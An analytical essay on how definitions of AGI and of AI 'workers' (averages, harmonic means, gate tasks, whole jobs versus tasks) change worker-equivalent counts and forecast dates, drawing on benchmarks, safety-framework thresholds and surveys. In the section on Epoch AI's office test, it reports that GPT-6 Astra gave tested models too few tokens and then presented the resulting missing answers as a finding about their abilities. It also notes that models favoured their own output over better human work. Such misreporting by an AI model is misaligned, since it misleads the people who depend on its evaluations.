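The speeds in the office example are for work of equal quality. If a copy could never run the project to the employer's standard, its speed on that task would be zero, and so would the harmonic mean, whatever its other speeds. If the job fails without the project, the project is a gate task, and a million copies would supply no complete workers unless someone else took it over.

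*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example with invented results. A law firm uses an AI tool to draft research memos, and its lawyers review every draft. For each type of request, the firm wants strong evidence that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect. The tool also fails for a type of request if even one final memo contains a citation that nobody can trace.

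The review cut the number of defective memos on termination clauses from 38 in 200 to 1 in 200 and left no untraceable citations, so the tool passed on those requests. On requests about reasonable notice, 18 of 200 memos were still defective after review, and two untraceable citations remained. The tool failed on those requests despite its good results on termination clauses. Reynolds also has the firm record the lawyers' time separately, because minutes and defects have no common scale. The same applies to a worker count, where a speed of 10 on one task can't make up for a false citation on another.

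Even where the tool passed, the lawyers were needed, because 19% of the memos would have been defective without their review. The firm could count the tool and its reviewers together as a certain number of workers, but not the tool alone.

A low success rate is equivalent to slowness only if failures are random and easy to spot. In that case, a copy that succeeds one time in four works at a quarter of the speed of one that always succeeds, and the harmonic mean still applies. But if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, or if every copy fails on the same cases, further attempts won't help and the task is a gate.

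A deadline, however, can make slowness disqualifying. If a client needs an answer today and the work takes a person four hours, an AI copy working at a tenth of human speed will take 40 hours and miss the deadline. More copies could help if they can divide the work, but not if each step depends on the one before.

### What a million copies amount to

The table compares these cases for a million copies with the invented office worker's skills. The copies work the same 40 hours a week as people, so the differences come only from how the office organises the work and whether the project is a gate task.

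| How the office uses the copies | Rule that fits | Equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|
| They keep the person's timetable, and all their output is useful | Ordinary average | 5.7 million |
| People run the projects, and copies do the other three tasks | Harmonic mean of three tasks | 3 million, on 90% of the hours |
| They do whole jobs and can spend more time on slow tasks | Harmonic mean of four tasks | 0.77 million |
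| They do whole jobs on the person's timetable | Minimum | 0.1 million |
| They do whole jobs, but cannot run projects to standard | Gate task | None |

Like Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers, the count of 3 million covers only part of the job, so anyone who quotes it has to add that people still do the other 10% of the hours.

A firm can find out which row describes it by measuring how long the copies take, whether their work meets the standard and whether the firm can use the extra output. Offices will often fall between the rows. For example, an extra draft may be worth something, though less than the first, and a firm may be able to move only some of its copies between tasks.

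### Indexes, rankings and hiring

The geometric mean would give 3.2 million workers for the same copies. It fits work in which the employer will always trade a percentage of one task for a fixed percentage of another. In the invented office, 10% more drafting would have to make up for about a third less project work, and few employers would keep accepting that trade as project work dwindled to very little.

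The geometric mean is more common in indexes that combine measures with no natural total. In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from an ordinary average to a geometric mean. Under the old rule, a country could fully offset a low health score with an equally large gain in income. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

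Licea-Kane's *Weighted Geometric Mean Selected for SPECviewperf Composite Numbers* describes a similar choice by a computer benchmarking group, which adopted a weighted geometric mean in May 1995 after more than a year of discussion. Human development has no total against which to check a rule, so the choice depends on which trade-offs people judge acceptable. A forecaster who counts workers, however, can compare the count with the number of jobs the AI copies finish.

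Prunty and colleagues use power means to judge how well AI models suit 18 kinds of office and manual work. They infer each model's level on abilities such as memory and planning from almost 20,000 test questions, then weight these levels by how much employees say each ability matters. The user can choose the exponent, and the default gives the geometric mean. A lower exponent suits work where one weak ability limits the whole result. They give the example that a person with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned the movements. A higher exponent suits work where people can make up for a weakness with a strength, such as using careful planning to compensate for a tendency to forget appointments.

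The ranking of six models changed little when the exponent was varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for 17 of the 18 activities at every setting tested, and lost its lead only on administrative work, at an exponent of 2. A company choosing the best model may therefore not need to worry much about the rule, because a model that is ahead on most abilities will usually rank first under any of them. The choice of rule affects the number of workers much more, as the invented office shows.

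Prunty and colleagues' results do not show which exponent real work follows. They also had to choose a rule for how abilities combine when a model answers a test question. They picked one that leans towards the weakest ability because it recovered the abilities of 20 simulated systems better than an ordinary average did. But the simulated systems answered by the same rule that the team then used to analyse them, and the team left testing on real tasks to future work. Their suitability scores also measure how important an ability is, not whether a model has enough of it, so a high score cannot rule out a gate task.

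Employers use both averages and cut-offs when hiring. A delivery company might average its interviewers' marks, so that good local knowledge makes up for a lack of experience, but it will reject anyone without a driving licence. Burnell and colleagues combine the two in a similar way for AI. Once a system has a score for each of their ten mental faculties, they ask whether it beats the human median on all ten. A higher level requires reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

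Hiring can rely mostly on averages because nearly all applicants meet the basic requirements. As Prunty and colleagues point out, employers look for the skills that set candidates apart and assume that everyone can perceive, reason and communicate well enough to work. A delivery company doesn't test whether an applicant will remember tomorrow what the manager said today, but it would have to test an AI copy for this.

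## What changes when the test is a whole job?

Under an occupation-level definition, the test is whether an AI can do a whole job, or a stated share of all jobs, to a standard that an employer accepts. This needs no formula for combining skills, and so no choice of exponent, because the job already combines them. For example, if a copy drafts well but loses track of a project, the employer sees that the project is late.

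A definition that requires a share of jobs has a problem of its own, which is what to take the share of. Suppose that occupation 1 makes up a share e₁ of all working hours and that AI can do a share a₁ of those hours to standard, and so on for the other occupations. Then:

share of work = e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … + eₙaₙ

share of jobs = the sum of e over the occupations where a = 1

An AI that could do 90% of the hours of work in every occupation, but never the last 10%, could not do any whole job. The invented office worker would be in that position if it could not run the project to standard. The share of work AI can do may be much larger than the share of jobs it can do, even when it has few weaknesses. If a job consists of 20 unrelated tasks and AI has a 95% chance of being able to do each one, the chance that it can do the whole job is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

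### Which jobs, how many, and compared with whom

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition isn't limited to computer work, so it also covers nursing and bricklaying. "Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter does not specify half of what. A system that could do 90% of the hours in every occupation would pass if the charter means a share of work, but fail if it means a share of whole jobs. "Humans" could mean typical workers or the best in the field. "Highly autonomous" is the strictest requirement because it rules out a system that needs a person to keep steering it.

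The "drop-in remote worker" is a more specific standard. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He meant an agent that joins a company as a new employee would, learns its software, messages colleagues and works independently for weeks to finish a project. The standard covers jobs that people can do remotely and compares the agent with an ordinary competent recruit. "Drop-in" means that the employer doesn't have to reorganise anything. A copy that is useful only after a firm has rebuilt its procedures would fail, even if the rebuilt firm got far more done. The definition also includes the invented office worker's worst task, the project that lasts for weeks.

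Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* rates AI systems on tasks instead of jobs. It considers how well a system performs and how wide a range of non-physical tasks it covers, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of these tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. "Skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill, so the paper would compare an AI's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. It placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest AGI level, "Emerging", which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

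Under DeepMind's later proposals, a system must match a human on more of the tasks, but the human is less skilled. A system could beat the median adult on all ten mental faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues and still be unable to do any skilled job, because the median adult cannot do an accountant's job either. The DeepMind Institute's definition refers to the human brain and does not mention jobs.

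AI research is the only job used as a threshold in companies' safety frameworks, which set out which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Companies single it out because an AI that could do it might speed up the development of its successors. In its 2025 versions, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at fully automating the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a higher threshold, which an AI reaches if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

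Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a high-performing mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The model does not have to replace anyone to reach this level. The "Critical" level requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

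| Definition | Jobs or tasks | Share required | Reference human |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | All economically valuable work | Most | Unspecified |
| Drop-in remote worker | Jobs that people can do remotely | The whole of the job it takes | A competent new employee |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Non-physical tasks | Most | The median adult with the skill |
| Anthropic's 2025 threshold | AI research at Anthropic | The whole of one post | An entry-level researcher |
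| Google DeepMind's automation threshold | AI research at Google | All the work of any such team | The team, at similar cost |
| OpenAI's "High" threshold | AI research at OpenAI | None, since it measures help to staff | A mid-career engineer as assistant |

Thresholds based on the pace of research avoid the question of what a job contains, but they make it hard to tell what caused a change. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic by METR. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment. A company could double its pace with AI assistance while every researcher kept their job, so the result is weak evidence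 about whether AI can do a whole job.

### A job title drawn around the weak skills

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still have to choose the question, turn it into a well-defined task and notice if the plan is going wrong, which are the parts of research that agents do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this and says that people also still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

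A detailed list of tasks makes it easy to define a job around what AI can already do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into six phases and over sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A company could group the highest-rated tasks under one job title and announce that AI had automated the whole occupation.

In the invented office, the job title can greatly change how many workers the same copy counts as. A "drafting and coding assistant" would do the two tasks at which the copy is fastest. These take a person 28 hours and the copy 4, so one copy would count as seven assistants. As an office worker, it counts as 0.77 of a person, or as zero if the project is a gate task.

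Human interns also work under direction, so OpenAI's title is not unreasonable. But firms take on interns partly because they expect them to need less direction over time, and the definition does not require that of the AI. A forecaster can guard against convenient titles by using occupations that employers were hiring for before the AI existed. Even then, an occupation's tasks change as people hand some of them to machines. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would also work "under human supervision", so any comparison with a human researcher would have to account for the amount of supervision.

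### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's November 2026 report estimates how often agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. According to EconoTimes, agents in October completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied more by kind of work than by task length, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

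These are success rates on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that the choices may have changed. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall rate is:

(0.26 × 60%) + (0.74 × 10%) = 23%

If researchers learn which tasks suit agents, so that 72% of the delegated tasks are easy, the rate rises to 46%. Better delegation alone could double the rate. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the rate. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, which suggests that the figures could understate how much the agents improved.

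Whether the success rates are biased upward or downward, they cover only the delegated tasks. A whole-job test would also have to include the tasks that researchers kept.

Even within the delegated part, an agent that finishes nearly half the tasks is far from able to do the job unaided. Suppose a working week consists of 13 three-hour tasks, and success on each is independent of the others. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time would complete the whole week unaided about once in 24,000 weeks. At a 90% success rate, it would do so about one week in four, and it would need about 95% for an even chance. Human researchers also fail and ask for help, so an employer would not require a perfect week. Comparing the agent with them would require their rate of unaided success on the same tasks.

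An agent that needs human help can still save a lot of labour. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. By that estimate, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, so agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a worker for each person who remains. The estimate assumes those six people are still there, so it doesn't measure the value of agents working alone, which a whole-job definition requires.

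Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The division of work between agents and people had apparently changed between the two models.

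The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, so the figure is a share of work, not of jobs. The measure relies partly on ratings by Claude and allows human supervision, which OpenAI's measure of unaided success excludes. We therefore can't tell which company has automated more of its research by comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 46%.

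### Epoch AI's employee standard

Epoch AI's office test avoids selective delegation because Epoch AI chooses the tasks itself. The idea began with the researcher Anson Ho, who gave AI agents a set of tasks from his own job, as he describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* The agents failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Stewart reports that in the larger office test, in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, such as drafting short research articles.

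A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is a failure, because Epoch AI would reject or revise work with that score if a person had submitted it. The marks may also come from the easier parts of the grading sheet. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities.

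No model passed any task in the November round. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An employer relying on the index would have expected them to be about equally useful. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness in a worker who is supposed to check its own results.

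One of these verdicts changed when the models were compared with a different human. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but not an employee's. A firm that normally hires contractors for such analysis could count the models as able to do the task, but a firm that uses its own employees could not.

No model passed any task, partly because Epoch AI drops tasks from the test once AI can do them. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test maintained this way will always show a low pass rate, however much of the office's work AI has taken over. The test is therefore good evidence that whole jobs at Epoch AI still need people, but a poor measure of the share of work AI can do there. It also covers only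 one small research organisation, whose standards may be higher than those of many employers.

### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

Two larger tests compare AI's work with that of paid professionals, and their results differ greatly. OpenAI published one of them, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, such as finance, health care and manufacturing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other experts from the same occupation compare the AI's version with the human one, without knowing which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

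The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, averaging about 25 hours each. An agent must complete the whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what the professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

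OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval in December 2025, and GPT-5.5 about 85% in April 2026. The same models scored 2.5% and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The highest score on that index, published in July 2026, was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so the best possible score is probably higher now.

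The two tests use nearly the same pass mark, a result at least as good as a professional's, so the pass mark can't explain a gap this large. The difference in the tasks matters much more. Most GDPval tasks require a document, slides or a spreadsheet, which language models can produce by writing text and code. Many Remote Labor Index projects require a 3D model, a video or an audio track, which the agent has to make with the software professionals use. For one project, the agent had to redesign an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone and deliver the 3D model and realistic images.

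Length does not seem to explain why models do worse on the freelance projects, even though these are longer than most GDPval tasks. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Success depended more on the kind of work. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music or playtesting a game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

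Scale AI analysed hundreds of failures from the index's launch and found that 45.6% were below the standard a client would accept. Another 35.7% included incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos or empty folders. Later models produce much better work, but it can still be misleading. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

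Graders had to open the 3D file to catch that, and AI judges often don't. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times the human graders' 6.3%, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. This is a reason for caution about other results that depend on AI graders, such as those in OpenAI's September report, where OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. However, research code is often easier to check than a bathroom design.

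The result also depends on how projects are weighted. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports an automation rate of 2.5% for the best agent at launch, or six projects out of 240. According to Scale AI, that agent, Manus, earned $1,720. The projects were worth about $144,000 in total, so Manus completed 1.2% of the work by value. This share is lower because its six projects paid an average of $287, compared with $600 for the whole set. A definition based on "economically valuable" work would presumably use the 1.2% figure.

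Cost matters if the definition requires AI to be cheaper than people as well as good enough. Each Fable 5 project had a budget of up to $150. If every project used all of it, each accepted project would have cost:

$150 ÷ 0.158 = $949

That is more than the average fee, and it excludes the cost of paying a person to find the 38 acceptable results among the 240. The true cost was probably lower, since many projects would not have reached the limit. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the AI would also waste less money.

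Neither benchmark tests a whole occupation. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A freelance designer also has to find the client, agree on the brief, collect the files and deal with changes halfway through, all of which the benchmark tasks leave out. An automation rate of 15.8% therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace 15.8% of freelancers. If its successes are spread across many fields, it may be unable to do any one freelancer's complete job.

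GDPval's high scores are compatible with the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. AI could often match professionals when someone had prepared everything it needed for a document, but rarely on a complete commission that needed specialised software. For a forecaster, GDPval comes closer to measuring the share of office tasks AI can do, while Epoch AI's employee standard comes closer to measuring whether an office would let AI do those tasks alone.

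### How the wording moves forecasts

A survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the clearest evidence that people treat jobs and tasks differently. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and it released the results in January 2024. It asked some of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups had to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

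The combined forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation at about the same time.

The seven-decade gap probably has more to do with how the survey asked its questions than with anything a job requires beyond its listed tasks, such as taking responsibility for the result or deciding which task to do next. Deciding what to do next is itself a task, so this could hardly account for seven decades. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents considered several particular ones, including truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That would bring the hardest cases to mind, while "every task" is abstract enough that people may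 think of typical tasks. AI Impacts could not explain the gap, but suggested that it might be an effect of framing.

In the 2022 edition of the survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. In about a year, the forecast moved 13 years closer for tasks and 48 years closer for occupations, so neither date is stable enough to plan around. But asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed the forecast more than a year of rapid AI progress that included the release of GPT-4.

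Requiring AI to do "every" occupation also gives a later date than requiring "most", for the same reason that a minimum is lower than an average. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, and the dates when AI can first do each one follow a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of five years. AI could do most occupations by 2040, but we would expect it to take until 2056, about 3.24 standard deviations later, to do the last one. With a standard deviation of ten years, the expected date for the last would be 2072, while the date for "most" would stay the same. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could therefore give dates decades apart because one uses OpenAI's "most" and the other uses "every".

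In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June. Leaving out physical jobs should make the date earlier, while setting the bar at the 90th percentile and including every other occupation should make it later.

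Those dates are medians calculated on the assumption that the milestone arrives this century, so they are earlier than ordinary medians. If a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of reaching it by 2100, a conditional median of 2050 means a 35% chance by 2050. That forecaster's ordinary median would be later than 2050.

The superforecasters' 2047 therefore does not confirm the 2047 from AI Impacts, even though the years match. The AI Impacts forecast covers every task, including physical ones, compares AI with an ordinary human worker, and gives the year by which arrival has an even chance. The superforecasters' forecast covers only non-physical occupations, sets the bar at the 90th percentile, and leaves out the possibility that AI never reaches it this century.

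## How far does the count move when the definition changes?

Changing the definition changes a count of workers as well as a forecast date, and recounting one published estimate shows by how much. Li and Bye estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 will be equivalent to 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, based on hours alone. A recount can therefore keep the chips, the models and the 40-hour week fixed, and change only which hours qualify as work.

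### One estimate under six rules

Each recount is a single multiplication:

recount = full-time equivalents in hours × share of the work that meets the standard

The shares come from tests of AI at work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives success rates for OpenAI's agents of 46% on delegated research tasks and 25% on code that runs finished models. The best model in Epoch AI's office test averaged 82% of the marks, though Hong found that none met the employee standard.

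| What counts as work | Share | Full-time equivalents | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour a session is switched on | 100% | 140 to 700 million | A failed hour is worth as much as a productive one |
| Average marks in Epoch AI's office test | 82% | 115 to 574 million | Part marks are worth part of a worker |
| Unaided success on research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 64 to 322 million | A failure costs running time and nothing else |
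| Unaided success at writing code that runs models | 25% | 35 to 175 million | All work is as hard for AI as this |
| A week of 13 research tasks without a failure | 0.004% | 6,000 to 29,000 | Successes are independent, and one failure spoils the week |
| Every task at Epoch AI's employee standard | 0% | None | One failed task disqualifies the copy |

Every row assumes that all the chips are in use and sessions run day and night. Every row except the top one also assumes that agents work at human speed.

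The table illustrates how the definition changes the count. Its range of 64 to 322 million is not a reliable estimate of how many jobs AI could fill, because the data do not represent the whole economy. The success rates come from research work at one company, on tasks its staff chose to delegate, and the office tasks come from one small organisation.

Speed alone could undo most of these adjustments. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time finishes as much as a person if it works about 2.2 times as fast, because 1 ÷ 0.46 is 2.17. If it did three-hour tasks in half an hour, the 46% row would rise to between 390 million and 1.9 billion. Failures could pull the count the other way. OpenAI's rate is a share of tasks, and an agent that is stuck may run for longer than one that succeeds. If failed attempts took twice as long as successful ones, successes would fill only 30% of the running time:

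0.46 ÷ (0.46 + 0.54 × 2) = 0.30

The same row would then fall to between 42 million and 209 million.

The 82% and the 0% come from the same office test, with the same tasks and standard, so the rule for combining results accounts for the whole difference between 115 to 574 million workers and none. The zero is partly due to the choice of tasks, because Hong and colleagues drop tasks that models can already do. If the chart-making task they removed were restored, a model would pass one task in twelve. A rule that counts the share of tasks passed would then give 12 to 58 million workers, if every task had equal weight, while a rule that requires every task would still give none.

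### Definition against anchor

Forecasters disagree about the anchor as well as the definition. The anchor is the amount of computing that stands for one person's work. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI applied several anchors to the same supply of 19 trillion tokens a day, so their effects can be compared directly. The next table applies OpenAI's 2026 success rates to that supply. Those rates are for models later than GPT-5, so only the relative sizes of the counts matter.

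| One person's day | No adjustment | 46% success | 25% success | Unmet gate task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 8 million tokens | 2.4 million | 1.1 million | 0.6 million | 0 |
| Software tasks, 800,000 tokens | 24 million | 11 million | 6 million | 0 |
| Thinking, 240,000 tokens | 80 million | 37 million | 20 million | 0 |

The count increases by a factor of 33 from the top of a column to the bottom. It falls by at most a factor of four along a row before the gate task reduces it to zero. Under a soft rule, a forecaster would therefore learn more from measuring how many tokens a task takes than from refining the success rate. The gap is even wider with anchors based on the brain or typing speed, which spread the count over a factor of about 1,700.

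*Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, estimates the count from price. On a set of software tasks, about $80 of AI use replaced 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 per hour of labour. That is about half the cost of renting an H100 chip for an hour, so OpenAI's 480,000 H100s would supply 960,000 hours of labour every hour, equal to 2.9 million people working eight-hour days. This result is close to the lowest count in the table but only weakly confirms it, because both figures rest on METR's software tasks.

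A count can also contain an unstated assumption about the working week. The same post estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2024 could supply 8 million hours of labour every hour, and compares this with a billion knowledge workers to get about 1%. That comparison treats the workers as working all 168 hours of the week, as the chips do. If they work 40 hours, the chips match 34 million workers, or over 3%.

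A soft rule has to cut the count to about 3% to matter as much as the 33-fold spread in anchors. A single success rate rarely cuts it that far, but requiring success on a chain of tasks can. At 46% per task, the chance of finishing a week's tasks unaided is about 1 in 24,000, a bigger effect than any disagreement about anchors. At 90% per task, the chance is about 1 in 4, and the choice of anchor matters more. So the same kind of rule can act almost like a gate with this year's models and like a mild discount a few years later.

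An unmet gate task overrides the anchor, because the count is then zero however many chips there are. The count is harder to state when it's unclear whether the gate task has been met. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that some task still blocks the whole job, and expects 100 million workers if nothing does. The mean is 30 million, which the forecaster is sure is wrong. The median is zero, which leaves out the 30% chance of 100 million. It's better to publish both the chance that a task still blocks the job and the count if none does.

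The definition and the anchor are also connected, because harder jobs can need more hardware per copy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's stock of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 while running Kimi K2.6, an open model. The estimate is 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. The longer input takes more calculation, and the chips have to reread it from memory as they generate each new token.

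At 240,000 tokens per person per day, the short requests would amount to 7.2 billion workers and the long ones to 180 million. A definition that includes weeks-long projects probably requires copies that hold a lot of text in context, so it could reduce the count by a factor of up to 40 even if the copies meet the definition. Multiplying a count based on short requests by a success rate would miss this reduction.

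### Smooth and sudden counts

Over several years, the choice of rule affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in one year. The figure rests on an index, described by Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that rates chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by their speed at arithmetic. If the growth continued for three years:

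4.6 × 4.6 × 4.6 = 97

The invented office worker shows how this affects each rule. Suppose that a firm can run a million copies now, that its capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, and that the copies' speeds at drafting, coding and checking stay the same. Only their performance on the weeks-long project changes. In one version, the copies can run projects to standard from the start, and their speed rises steadily from a tenth of human speed to full human speed over three years. In the other, they cannot run projects to standard until the end of the third year, when they reach human speed at once.

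| Years from now | Copies | Ordinary average | Whole jobs, slow projects | Whole jobs, projects as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 5.7 million | 0.8 million | 0 |
| 1 | 4.6 million | 26 million | 6 million | 0 |
| 2 | 21 million | 120 million | 41 million | 0 |
| 3 | 97 million | 560 million | 240 million | 240 million |

The ordinary average rises smoothly, and the project barely affects it. Each copy counts as 5.7 workers before the gap closes and 5.8 afterwards, so almost all the growth comes from chips. The slow-project column, which uses the harmonic mean, rises faster than capacity because each copy also improves. The gate column stays at zero for three years, so a forecaster who watched only that column would have had no warning before it reached 240 million, the same number as the column beside it.

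The jump is so large because copies share a model. A developer who fixes a weakness in the model can give the improvement to every copy the chips can run, whereas an employer has to train people one at a time. The size of the jump therefore depends on when the fix comes. If it had come a year earlier, the first count above zero would have been 53 million, and if it had come a year later, over a billion.

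The work that gets done changes much less abruptly. After two years, 21 million copies could already do the drafting, coding and checking for 70 million jobs, with 7 million people running the projects. A year later, copies could do the whole of 243 million jobs. The number of jobs served grows by a factor of about 3.5, less than the number of copies does, because the copies now spend some of their time running projects. The need for the 7 million people does disappear suddenly. The gate column is therefore the right one for anyone asking what copies could do alone, but it exaggerates the change for an employer that already uses people and copies together.

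Including several occupations would also make the count rise more gradually. Hong and colleagues expect models to pass the human standard on one task after another, with people handing over each task as that happens. Different occupations have different hardest tasks, so AI would probably become able to do whole jobs at different times. The count would then rise in many steps, some of them large. It would rise in a single jump only if the definition required AI to do every task in every occupation.

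### The limits of one year's growth

The factor of 97 assumes that one year's growth repeats for two more years, and other measures give much lower figures. In Epoch AI's modelling, the capacity to run one fixed AI model grows 3.4 times a year. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

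| What grows | Growth in a year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | 97 times |
| Capacity to run a fixed model | 3.4 times | 39 times |
| Total AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 36 times |
| Raw computing power, in Li's comparison | 2.6 times | 18 times |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 16 times |

A small difference in the yearly rate becomes a sixfold difference after three years. The same problem appears with chip sales, where, according to Stewart, the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Three more years at that rate would have multiplied the quarterly addition by 216, while three years at the later rate multiply it by 16.

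Hardware limits give a reason to expect growth in agent capacity to slow. Running a model takes both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. Epoch AI estimates that bandwidth is growing 4.1 times a year and arithmetic 3.4 times. Agents that work through long texts depend mostly on bandwidth, so they benefit from its faster growth for a while. Eventually arithmetic becomes the limit, and growth in agent capacity falls towards 3.4 times a year. Also, a year in which new chips were much better suited to agents than the old ones may not be typical.

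Models that need more hardware could also reduce the number of copies. If the first model to run projects to standard needed ten times as much hardware per copy, a 97-fold rise in capacity would supply only about ten times as many copies as today. But once a model meets the standard, the cost of meeting it tends to fall. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If office work followed the same trend, a fixed budget would buy 13 times as many qualifying copies each year. Part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, so multiplying it by the growth in agent capacity would count that improvement twice.

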